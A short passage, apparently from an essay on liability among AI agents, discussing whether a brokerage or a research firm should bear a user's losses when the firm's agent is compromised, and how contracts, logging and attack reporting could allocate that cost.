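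Making the brokerage pay in full would give the user one party to claim from and encourage the brokerage to check orders. However, the research firm would have little financial reason to secure its own agent unless the brokerage could recover some of the money from the firm. The firms could agree on such repayments in a contract, along with rules for keeping logs and reporting attacks. If the financial assistant had found the research agent on the open web an hour earlier, there might be no contract, and the brokerage might not be able to find out who owned the agent.
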